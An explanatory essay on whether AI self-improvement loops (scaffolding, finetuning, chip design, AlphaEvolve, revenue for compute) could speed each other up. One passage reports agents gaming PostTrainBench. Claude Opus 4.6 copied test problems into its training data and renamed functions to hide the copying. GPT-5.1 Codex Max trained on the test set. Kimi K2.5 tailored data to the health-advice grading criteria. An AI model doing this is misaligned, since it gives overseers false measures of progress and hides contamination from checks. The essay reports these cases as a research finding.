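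In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the coding of Google's Gemma-3-4B, which scored 0% at the start. Claude found a public dataset, removed examples that overlapped with the test, and began training on 203,178 examples, too many to finish in the time allowed. After that training run timed out, Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed an error caused by a missing file, and reached 28.7%. A final training run with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The use of Claude cost $4.62.

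The best agent in the original study, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, with harder benchmarks weighted more heavily. The base models averaged 7.5%, and their developers' own finetuned versions averaged 51.1%. The difference between 7.5% and 23.2% overstates what the agent added, because base models often fail by answering in the wrong format. Showing them a few examples raised their average to 18.1%. Rank and colleagues expected that agents could reach around 30% mostly by teaching the models to follow instructions, but would need harder techniques to go much further.

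Agents have since passed that mark. On version 1.1 of the benchmark, which its designers tightened against cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol averages 36.2%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a scaffold that reaches 39.0% with GLM-5.2, which scores 31.7% in Claude Code. The scaffold draws on a library of more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the training process at a time, so the agent can tell what helped. The two versions seem roughly comparable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 22% on both.

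| Benchmark | Base models | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Developers' own versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5% | 94.4% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 69.5% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 64.0% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5% | 30.1% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
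| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3% | 26.4% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7% | 7.5% | 11.4% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 36.2% | 39.0% | 51.1% |

The agents beat the human teams on function calling, where a model must turn a request into a correctly written command. They trail on the other benchmarks, by a wide margin in creative writing and competition mathematics. The comparison is unfair to both sides. The human teams used thousands of GPU-hours but had to build one general assistant, while the agents trained a separate model for each benchmark and could neglect everything else. In a fairer test, an agent would have to train a single model that does well on all seven benchmarks.

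Some agents also cheated. An AI judge reviewed every run, and a run that broke the rules received only the base model's score. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original study, also had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the function-calling test, apparently because its questions were stored under the label "train". An automated loop would count such runs as progress, as it would with a flawed test of a scaffold.

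### Finetuning a model to finetune

PostTrainBench measures how well an agent improves other, smaller models. A feedback loop also requires agents to become better at finetuning as a result. Gao and colleagues tested one part of this. They turned datasets from research papers and an existing evaluation platform into 281 practice tasks, recorded stronger models working on them, and finetuned the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 324 good sessions.

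Its score on PostTrainBench rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above the 27.8 that GPT-5.5 reached in the same setup. The model improved its target in 11 of the 28 combinations before the training and in 26 afterwards. Much of this gain was in basic competence. The original model completed a successful training run in only 15 combinations, and the others often failed because its scripts did not work.

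So finetuning can make a model much better at finetuning. But the skill came from stronger models, and a model at the frontier has no stronger one to copy. Gao and colleagues also note that they did not use the new model to train its own successor, the step that would let the process repeat. The training helped little with AIME 2025. Practice runs on difficult mathematics had rarely produced a measurable improvement, so they supplied few examples to learn from.

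Agents also make little use of the cycle of reflection and retraining when they train models themselves. In the original PostTrainBench runs, nearly all of them relied on supervised finetuning, in which a model imitates example answers, usually from public datasets. Only Claude agents used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. The ten-hour limit may have discouraged reinforcement learning, and longer training causes its own delays, but the agents mostly applied standard methods. On Arena-Hard, Gao and colleagues found that large gains often came from imitating a bigger model, which again doesn't help at the frontier.

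### Work that is hard to check

Reflection and finetuning both depend on knowing whether an answer or a model has improved. This is easy to tell on mathematics problems with known answers and on code with good tests. A business strategy may take years to show results, and even then nobody knows how the alternative would have turned out. Cotton-Barratt gave a similar example in 2023, when he doubted that finetuning alone would soon make a model superhuman at building a profitable company.

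One response is to train the checker along with the model. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer is not enough. They trained one model to find faults in proofs and used its grades to train another to write proofs. As the proofs became harder to judge, they used more computation to check them and used the results to improve the checker. Given a lot of computing time, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90.

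This extends the cycle in an important way, since many proofs have no short answer that a program could check. Mathematicians can still largely agree on whether a proof is right. But for advice or writing, developers often have an AI judge grade answers against a list of criteria, and a model can learn to satisfy the list without giving better answers. In the original PostTrainBench runs, the agent Kimi K2.5 read the grading criteria for health advice and produced training data to match them.

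AI research lies somewhere in between. A finetuning experiment returns a benchmark score within hours, so it is a natural place for an automated loop to begin. Choosing which problem to work on for a year offers no such feedback. Gao and colleagues discarded practice tasks that an AI judge graded inconsistently, so their model had little chance to practise on work whose quality is hard to judge.

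## How quickly can AI improve and multiply the chips it runs on?

Unlike a finetuning experiment, an idea for a better chip takes years to produce results. Much of that time is spent manufacturing the chip in large numbers and installing it in data centres, which faster thinking speeds up only a little.

AI can increase the supply of computation by designing better chips for existing fabs to make, by improving the manufacturing process and its machines, or, with robots, by building more fabs. Better designs and processes form the chip technology loop, and more fabs form the chip production loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the time lag at many months for chip technology and years for chip production. "Many months" seems right for a new design but too short for a new kind of manufacturing machine, which may need a new fab to house it.

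### From design to data centre

OpenAI developed Jalapeño, the first chip it has designed, with the chip company Broadcom for inference, which means running trained models. To design a chip, engineers choose an architecture, describe the circuits in code, test them in simulation and turn the code into a physical layout of transistors and wires. AI can help with nearly all of this because it happens on computers. The design stage ends with tape-out, when the designers send the finished layout to the manufacturer, which for Jalapeño is TSMC in Taiwan.

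TSMC then makes masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. Lithography machines project these patterns onto a silicon wafer, and other machines etch, coat and clean it between exposures. AI can help calculate the masks and schedule the machines. But a wafer for an advanced chip goes through more than a thousand steps, mostly one after another, which takes about three months or more. Packaging then joins the chip to stacks of fast memory, and the bonding and testing add weeks.

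When the first chips come back from the fab, engineers look for faults. AI can speed up the search, but *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), which describes an AI system for chip design, points out that some faults require new masks and another fabrication run. The makers also have to raise the share of chips that work, build the racks and connect them to power and cooling. For this reason, Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* warns that a chip that reaches tape-out in nine months is not yet a product.

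| Date | Stage of Jalapeño |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the design team |
| Early 2025 | Engineers start writing the circuit code |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| First half of 2026 | First chips run in the lab |
| August 2026 | A revised version is in the fab |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |
| Late 2027 | Planned date for most of the production |

The nine months in OpenAI's announcements run from the first circuit code to tape-out, according to *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), ServeTheHome's report on OpenAI's talk at a chip conference. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. The whole path to large-scale production takes about 40 months. If AI had cut the nine months to one, most of the chips would arrive only eight months earlier, shortening the path by a fifth.

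Companies can work on several generations at once, so new chips can arrive more often than these delays suggest. Google worked on its TPU 8t and TPU 8i chips for two years (ITPro, *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*, 2026), yet it announced four new TPU systems in 2026 (Vahdat, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, 2026). But overlapping the generations does not make each cycle of the feedback loop shorter. The AI that runs on a new chip can help only with chips that are still being designed, and by then the next generation may already be in the fab.

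### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip handles one step of chip design called macro placement, deciding where large blocks such as memory should go. A good placement keeps the wires short without crowding them. AlphaChip learns by reinforcement learning, placing the blocks one at a time on a grid and receiving a score based on wire length, density and congestion once the layout is complete. In 2021 its developers claimed in *Nature* that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts.

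Other researchers tried to reproduce the results and disputed the claim. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) defended their system in *That Chip Has Sailed*, objecting that the critics had not trained it on other chips first, had used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, had stopped training too early and had tested it on outdated chip technology. They also pointed to its use in real products. Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in its TPU v5e, 15 in the TPU v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. *Nature* investigated the criticisms and upheld the article, with an addendum.

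Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, who had run the disputed tests, then repeated them with Google's own pretrained model, about ten times as many processes, longer training and designs for more modern chips. They report the results in the latest version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), from late 2025. They mainly compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and mostly keeps those that help. Annealing did better on AlphaChip's own score in six of nine cases and gave shorter wires in seven, while AlphaChip did better on timing in six. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six comparisons on the larger designs. On one of those designs, AlphaChip used about 24 times as much computation as annealing, and a commercial tool took 20 minutes to find a layout with shorter wires than either produced.

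Both sides could be right about the systems they tested. Google can train AlphaChip on its own TPU designs, which outsiders do not have, so its internal version may be much better than the public one. Google's growing use of AlphaChip suggests that its engineers find it helpful, but only Google has reported that advantage. Cheng and colleagues note that neither the data nor the code was fully public as of November 2025. Other researchers still treat expert-level placement as a goal. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) argues for using experts' layouts to learn what makes a layout good, since quality depends on much more than wire length.

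AlphaChip is therefore weak evidence for a fast chip loop. Even a perfect placement tool would speed up only one step of the design.

### Circuits, cell libraries and whole processors

Nvidia reports a larger saving on a different task. Whenever it moves to a new manufacturing process, it must redraw a library of up to 3,000 standard cells, the small circuits from which engineers build a chip. William Dally, its chief scientist, says in Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* that this used to take eight people about ten months. Nvidia's system NVCell now does it overnight on a single GPU. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, a program checks each cell against the manufacturer's rules, and NVCell receives a reward for every violation it removes and a small penalty for every step. The task suits reinforcement learning because the checker returns a clear result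 immediately.

Dally also says that another system, PrefixRL, designs arithmetic circuits that are 20% to 30% better than human designs. These figures are Nvidia's own and cover only parts of the design process. Saving ten months on a cell library brings a new GPU forward by ten months only if everything else was waiting for the library. Dally says that AI is still a long way from designing a chip without human input, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*.

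OpenAI used its models more broadly on Jalapeño, to help engineers explore possible circuits and check changes. The team could still make major changes up to the day it froze the circuit code. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI reduced the area of the chip's matrix engines by 10% and the area of another type of processing unit by 8%. If matrix engines filled 40% of a chip, shrinking them by 10% would free only 4% of its area. That is useful, but far smaller than the gain from a new generation of chips.

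The chip as a whole performs much better than that. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) claims 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's lab, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the fairer comparison. Jalapeño still beat Rubin on work per watt but was about level on cost. Most of this advantage probably comes from designing the chip specifically for language models.

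AI's contribution to the nine-month schedule is also hard to estimate. OpenAI (2026) credits its models, Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between its software and hardware teams, without separating their effects. Separating them would require developing the same chip with and without AI, and no company has published such a comparison.

AI agents can also design small processors from start to finish. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, gave their company's agent a 219-word description of a simple processor. Within 12 hours, it produced complete layouts that ran at 1.48 GHz in simulation and performed about as well as a low-end laptop chip from 2011. But the processor measures 0.07 by 0.07 millimetres, less than 1/100,000 of the area of the largest AI chips. Nobody has manufactured it, because its design follows the rules of an academic model of a manufacturing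 process rather than those of a real fab. Two months later, an improved version of the agent designed a more complex chip, an AI accelerator, in 80 hours.

In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents tested their processor designs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire with software. This lets agents learn from physical hardware without waiting for a fab to make each design, although an FPGA cannot reproduce the speed or the manufacturing faults of a finished chip. The agents wrote the code, while a human set the goals, suggested the main ideas and approved the work.

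AI can also make programs run faster on a chip after its design is fixed. OpenAI says that for selected parts of one model, AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on Jalapeño as programs by human experts. Such gains reach every installed chip almost at once, so they are more like software progress than hardware progress.

### Better manufacturing processes and machines

A fab can also produce more from the same machines by raising its yield, the share of chips that work. If a wafer holds 60 large AI chips, raising the yield from 60% to 80% increases the number of working chips from 36 to 48, or by a third.

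AI can search sensor readings and images for the causes of defects and suggest new machine settings, which the fab then has to test on real wafers. A small adjustment in one step can cause a fault hundreds of steps later, and some faults appear only when the fab runs at full volume. A leading chipmaker typically takes one to two years to bring a new process to a good yield. AI can reduce the number of trials, but each one still takes weeks or months. Chipmakers keep their yields secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much AI has already helped.

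Calculating masks has become much faster. Nvidia said in 2023 that its software could prepare a mask overnight, when it used to take two weeks. The speedup comes mainly from moving the calculation to GPUs rather than from AI, and it shortens a small part of the schedule.

Developing new machines takes far longer. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, delivered its first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) prototypes to research centres in 2006, but chipmakers began large-scale production with EUV machines only around 2019. AI might have shortened the research considerably, but engineers would still have had to build light sources and mirrors, run them for long periods and find out why they failed.

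### Fabs, memory, packaging and power

A leading-edge fab costs roughly $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. TSMC started building its first fab in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production in late 2024. In March 2025 it said it planned to invest a total of $165 billion there, for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre.

Machines account for most of the cost of a fab. An EUV machine costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and ASML, the only supplier, delivers several dozen a year. Customers wait 12 to 18 months for one. Assembly takes four or five months, and installation in the fab takes several more. If companies suddenly began building many more fabs, they would soon run short of machines unless ASML and its suppliers had expanded first.

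Making more AI chips also requires more high-bandwidth memory, which comes from only three large suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already claimed its entire output for 2026. The shortage was still affecting new chips in June 2026. TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell* reports that Broadcom's chief executive said that month that memory was reducing the company's profit on custom AI chips. Memory makers can expand, but they need to build new fabs to do so.

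Packaging capacity is easier and faster to expand than the number of advanced fabs. A shortage of packaging capacity limited the supply of AI chips in 2023 and 2024, and TSMC responded with plans to double its capacity in 2024 and again in 2025. Demand also rose, so packaging was still in short supply going into 2026.

Once the chips are made, they need electricity. Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI is currently limited by data-centre power rather than money or floor space, and Nvidia said the same of the industry in August 2026. Grid connections often take longer than building the data centre, so some companies install gas turbines on site. In *OpenAI's Jalapeño*, Peddie sees hardware supply and data-centre operations as the real constraints on the chip, and says OpenAI's near-term goal is to deploy 100 megawatts.

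The power shortage makes better chip designs more valuable. A company that cannot get more electricity can still do 50% more AI work by replacing its chips with new ones that do 50% more per watt.

### What if AI did all the office work ten times faster?

Suppose AI could do every digital office job in the chip industry, such as designing fabs, planning construction and analysing defects, at ten times human speed, but had no robots. If a new fab used to take 36 months, including 12 months of planning and other office work, the office work would now take about five weeks. The other 24 months would remain, because concrete has to harden, machines have to arrive, and test wafers spend months in production. The fab would therefore still take just over two years.

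On the sceptical view, AI would add little to fab output even over a decade. If advanced chip capacity would otherwise grow by 14% a year and AI raised this growth rate by 20% to 30%, to about 17% or 18%, capacity after ten years would be 4.7 to 5.3 times its starting level instead of 3.7 times. The 20% to 30% boost is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is sound as long as construction crews and equipment makers work much as they do now.

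This argument concerns the number of chips, but automated design can improve each chip without a new fab. Better designs take time to spread, though. If a company has a million chips and adds 500,000 with twice the performance, it has the equivalent of two million old chips, compared with 1.5 million under the old design. Doubling the performance of new chips therefore raises its total computation by only a third that year. The effect grows as the company replaces its older chips. For the first few years, better chip design seems the most plausible way for AI to speed up hardware progress, and it weakens the case that hardware would contribute almost nothing.

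Another reply is that rising AI revenue can pay for more expansion. Chipmakers are cautious about building fabs because an empty one loses billions, so large advance orders could persuade them to build many more. The money would have little effect on output in the first two years. But a 14% growth rate reflects what the industry expects to sell, so it could be far too low if customers would pay for much more.

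Robots could change the estimate most because they could build fabs, along with the machines and power plants that fabs need. The usual objection is that robots would add little inside a fab, where machines already move and process the wafers and people mainly do repairs, but this applies only to running fabs. Robots would shorten some of the building work by continuing through the night. More importantly, they would allow many projects to proceed at once. Each foundation would still need about a month for its concrete to reach full strength, but a company could lay a hundred of them at the same time.

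Physical delays therefore limit how soon the first new fab can open much more than how many can open together. If each round of expansion took three years and tripled capacity, three rounds would multiply capacity by 27 in nine years, compared with about 3.3 at 14% annual growth. This would require very many capable robots, and ASML's suppliers, memory makers and power companies would have to grow just as fast. None of them is close to tripling every three years now, so the sceptical estimate is a better guide to the first few years than to a full decade with capable robots.

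## How do gains in one loop speed up the others?

A faster chip speeds up every program that runs on it, including the search for better scaffolds and the training of the next model. Better software can in turn design circuits or get more work out of the chips a company already owns. Cotton-Barratt's "vortex" depends on links like these. If the loops didn't affect one another, their combined effect would be little more than the sum of their separate gains.

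Each of the four kinds of gain could speed up the other three, which makes twelve possible links. The link from scaffolding to chips has two rows in the table because software can make better use of installed chips much sooner than it can improve the design of new ones.

| Link | What passes along it | How soon | Observed or argued for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding → reflection | Memory and tools that let a model think for longer without losing its place | At once | Observed: keeping earlier reasoning and condensing long records almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 |
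| Scaffolding → finetuning | Agents that prepare data and run the training | Hours to days | Observed on small models: the TrainExplorer scaffold raised GLM-5.2's result from 31.7% to 39.0% |
| Scaffolding → installed chips | Better scheduling and faster low-level programs | Days to months | Observed at Google, with overall gains of about 1% |
| Scaffolding → new chips | Agents that write and test circuits | Years | Observed for parts of a chip |
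| Reflection → scaffolding | More thought about why earlier runs failed | Hours to days | Mostly argued for: models rewrite their scaffolds, but the experiments did not isolate the effect of thinking time |
| Reflection → finetuning | Correct solutions to train on | Days to months | Observed in DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reflection → chips | A more thorough search through possible designs | Years | Argued for |
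| Finetuning → scaffolding | A model that writes better scaffold code | Weeks to months | Partly observed: GPT-4 could improve its own improver and GPT-3.5 could not, but the two differ in more than finetuning |
| Finetuning → reflection | The habit of working through a problem at length | When training ends | Observed in R1-Zero |
| Finetuning → chips | Models that specialise in chip design | Years | Argued for; the nearest evidence comes from specialised systems such as NVCell |
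| Chips → scaffolding | More candidate scaffolds tested per day | Once installed | Argued for |
| Chips → reflection | More thinking per second and per dollar | Once installed | Observed: OpenAI reports more AI work per watt on Jalapeño |
| Chips → finetuning | More practice attempts and more experiments | Once installed | Argued for, on the strong ground that training uses a great deal of computation |

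The slow links are the ones that lead to new chips, because it takes years to get from a chip design to a full data centre. Gains in scaffolding, reflection and finetuning take months at most to speed each other up, so they could do so many times before the first improved chip arrives.

The evidence for single links between loops is much better than the evidence for a full cycle through several links. Suppose a scaffold improves by 10% and each link passes on half of the gain. Reflection then improves by 5%, finetuning by 2.5% and the next scaffold by 1.25%. An experiment could confirm each link in this example, but a second cycle would add almost nothing.

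### Machine learning that optimises scaffolding

Cotton-Barratt also raised the possibility of using machine learning to find the most effective scaffolding. An engineer building a scaffold by hand might compare three ways of prompting a model to check its work. A learning system could vary the prompts, the tools and the order of the steps, test thousands of combinations and keep the best. More computation would then lead directly to better scaffolds, so any gain in chips or training methods would also speed up the scaffolding loop.

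He discussed this alongside the "bitter lesson", the AI researcher Richard Sutton's observation that general methods using more computation keep overtaking systems that people build their own knowledge into. On this view, training that optimises the model and its scaffold together will eventually outperform hand-built scaffolds. Cotton-Barratt replied that developers could also search among scaffolds that language models propose. This search would still benefit from more computation, and the models' knowledge would help it avoid many useless combinations.

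The Darwin Gödel Machine already searches in roughly this way, so the link exists, but the search may not be the best use of computation. On command-line tasks, Wang and colleagues got better results from repeated attempts with the old scaffold than from evolving a new one.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's white paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that combines proposals from language models with automatic selection, and applies this to other programs rather than its own scaffold. The user provides a problem description, a simple starting program and a way to score the results. Gemini Flash, a fast model, suggests many changes, while the more capable Gemini Pro suggests fewer but better ones. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new program, stores it in a database and includes some of the promising ones in later prompts. The database also preserves variety so that the search does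 not settle on one approach too early.

AlphaEvolve is useful for studying a mixed takeoff because a single scaffolded system improved data centres, training and chip design. Google DeepMind, which built the system, reported these results.

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported gain | What benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling of jobs in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources | Everything Google runs |
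| A matrix-multiplication kernel used in Gemini | Kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% | Later Gemini models, and so AlphaEvolve |
| FlashAttention, a kernel used in many language models | Up to 32.5% faster | Models that use it on GPUs |
| An arithmetic circuit for Google's TPU chips | Unnecessary bits removed, no figure for the benefit | A later generation of chips |
| The work of optimising kernels | Days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort | Engineers' time |

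A kernel is a small program that carries out one heavily used operation on a chip. In the second row, making a kernel 23% faster cut total training time by only 1%, which is typical of this kind of work. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so this one must have accounted for only about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5%. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that kernels have limited room to improve. A kernel that already uses half of what the chip can do can at most double in speed, whereas some other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude.

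The gains are worth a lot of money but are tiny as a step in a takeoff. If Google had a million chips, recovering 0.7% of them would be like getting 7,000 chips for free. But the scheduling and training gains together give Google only about 1.7% more effective compute for training Gemini. That is about a week of ordinary progress if training efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, as it has for reaching GPT-2's performance.

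Feeding the gain back changes little. Suppose AlphaEvolve made one such pass a year, and each 1% of extra effective compute made the next year's gain 0.5% larger. After ten passes, effective compute would be up 19.2%, compared with 18.4% without this feedback.

A good objection to this calculation is that Google can run many searches at once. A hundred separate improvements of 1% would multiply to 2.7-fold, about a year's worth of progress. But a takeoff would require improvements to keep arriving faster, and the easiest ones are found first. Saving expert time may therefore matter more than the 1% gain, because it lets engineers attempt many more optimisations.

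A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. It had also found, in two days instead of months, better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, said that a circuit AlphaEvolve proposed was now part of the company's next-generation chips. The follow-up gives no newer figure for Gemini's training time. Neither announcement tests whether a better Gemini makes AlphaEvolve find larger gains, which would be the most informative test of the loop.

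Some customers had larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Substrate, a semiconductor company, made its lithography calculations several times faster. Engineers had probably tuned Klarna's code less than Gemini's, which would leave AlphaEvolve more to improve.

People also do part of the work in each pass. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months working out the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A faster Gemini would shorten the search but not necessarily this preparation.

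### From 3x to 52x on a training task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a far larger improvement on similar work. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about three times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a speedup of about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of four times.

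This is strong evidence that newer models are much better at one kind of AI research. It is also direct evidence of a link between the loops, since better models can speed up the code that trains models. But the 52x result implies far less than a 52-fold speed-up of AI development as a whole.

Every model in the test starts from the same code. Mythos Preview did not build on the faster version that Opus 4 had produced, so the rise from 3x to 52x shows growing skill rather than compounding speed-ups. The starting code must also have had a lot of room for improvement. At a frontier company, engineers have already spent years tuning the main training code, and AlphaEvolve's 23% kernel speed-up there cut training time by 1%. The systems and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but well-tuned starting code probably explains much of the difference.

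The model's small size also matters, because a technique that works on a small job may not help with a large training run. Large runs spread the work over thousands of chips, and much of the difficulty lies in moving data between them and recovering when a chip fails.

Faster code does not make the trained model more capable. The company benefits by putting the computation it saves to other uses, and the amount saved depends on how much of its computation such code was using. If small experiments took up a tenth of the total, making them three times as fast would free 6.7% of it, and making them 52 times as fast would free 9.8%.

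Anthropic chose the goal and the measure of success in advance. It says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its ability to choose which goals to pursue.

Agents in another Anthropic experiment had more freedom, proposing and running all their own experiments to find a way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computation. However, people had still chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. So even agents that design their own experiments may produce gains that shrink when applied to the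 next frontier model.

### Revenue that buys compute

The links so far are technical, but there is also an economic one. A developer can earn more money from a more capable model and spend it on chips. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three uses for the chips. Training compute makes the next model more capable directly, experiments help researchers find better algorithms, and inference lets AI systems do some of that research. The developer can also buy better training data with the revenue.

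Suppose a model that is 1% more capable earns 2% more revenue, the company increases its compute in proportion, and 1% more compute makes the next model 0.3% more capable. The loop's strength is then 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If it exceeded one, the company's progress could accelerate even if AI did none of its research.

The simpler models hold purchased compute fixed. Once revenue from better AI pays for compute, those purchases become part of a loop, while investors' money remains an outside input. This distinction matters because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, investment still pays for most of AI companies' spending, even though their revenues have typically grown about threefold a year. Investors can speed up the link between revenue and compute by paying for chips years before the revenue arrives. They can also break it by losing confidence, even if AI keeps improving.

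The loop is weaker for the industry than for one company. One company that doubles its budget can roughly double its chips without affecting the price much. If all companies double their budgets but fabs can supply only 30% more chips, prices rise by about 54% and each company gets 30% more chips. The rest of the added spending goes to chipmakers through higher prices. They may use it to build more fabs, but that takes several years.

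Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, apply the same idea to the whole economy. In their model, growth becomes explosive once every dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. They calculate that automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward that threshold as automating a task in producing ordinary goods, because diminishing returns have historically been much weaker in hardware. This is a reason to take the slow links in the table seriously. But the figure measures how much automation it takes to cross the threshold, not how soon growth would follow, and the calculation assumes that tasks only people can do never hold back the rest.

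### Competition for the same chips

Earning revenue also competes with training for chips, since a chip serving customers cannot train a model at the same time. The software loops compete with each other too. Searching for scaffolds, thinking for longer and practising for reinforcement learning all draw on the same supply of computation.

Suppose a company moves a fifth of its research chips from finetuning to a search for better scaffolds. If finetuning progress has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to compute, it slows by about 11%. Overall progress speeds up only if the search adds more than finetuning loses. It may well do so, since the first chips a company gives to a neglected loop often produce the most progress, but the net gain is smaller than the scaffold's improvement alone.

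Companies publish little about how they divide their compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other training. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but we don't know how much less. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would barely affect other research, while a rise from 0.3% to 30% would take nearly a third of the research compute away from other uses.

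Better chips ease the loops' competition for computation by increasing the supply for all of them, as does the 0.7% of Google's computing capacity that AlphaEvolve recovered. Reflection tends to make the competition worse, because longer thinking uses more computation on every question.

### When gains overlap

Two improvements can also fix the same problem. Suppose a model solves 40 out of 100 tasks. A new scaffold alone raises this to 60, and so does finetuning alone, so each fixes 20 of the 60 failures. With both, the score is 80 if they fix entirely different tasks and 60 if they fix the same ones. Multiplying the two 1.5-fold gains would give 90, which is too high in either case.

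Scaffolding and finetuning probably overlap in this way. Reinforcement learning has produced models that write out their reasoning unprompted, so instructing them to do so adds little. A scaffold that splits a job into small steps may similarly become unnecessary once the model can plan the whole job. It may even hinder the model, as the official ARC-AGI-3 harness did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers therefore have to redo some of their scaffolding work for each new model, just as they often have to retune kernels for each generation of chips.

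Scaffolding and reflection may overlap less than GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest. Moving from no reasoning to maximum reasoning raised its score by 27.5 points in the Standard harness, but by only 1.9 points in the Provider Adapter harness. However, the Provider Adapter score was already 96.7% without reasoning, which left little room for improvement. A harder test might show that scaffolding and reflection still increase each other's gains.

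Combined gains can also exceed the sum of the separate ones. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the original model, but in the evolved scaffold it beat the original model by 9.5 points.

Chips and training algorithms may reinforce each other in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms for the initial training of language models improved efficiency 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If so, more chips provide more computation and also make better algorithms more useful. Cunningham and colleagues also offer another explanation, that researchers looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more chips. If chips had been scarcer, researchers might have found methods that help small models more.

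## When is the combination faster than its fastest part?

Combining several gains can speed up progress even if they have no effect on one another, because each gain multiplies effective compute. Suppose that in one year a company makes its training methods twice as efficient, gets 1.5 times as much out of its models through better scaffolding, and gets 1.4 times as much computation from better chips. Its effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 1.4 = 4.2.

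| Source of gain | Gain per year | Time to double effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | 2x | 12 months |
| Scaffolding | 1.5x | 20.5 months |
| Chips | 1.4x | 24.7 months |
| All three | 4.2x | 5.8 months |

The combination is about twice as fast as better training methods alone. Together, the two slower gains multiply effective compute by 2.1, slightly more than better training methods do.

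This example has no feedback, so if the same gains arrive every year, effective compute grows 4.2-fold each year and the growth rate stays constant. Multiplication therefore supports Cotton-Barratt's claim only in the weakest sense of "faster", a higher rate of progress. Progress accelerates only if each year's gains make later gains larger.

### Loops that improve the same software

Cunningham and colleagues start with a single stock, the efficiency of AI algorithms. Better algorithms affect later research by making AI more capable, and also directly, by making the next improvement easier or harder to find.

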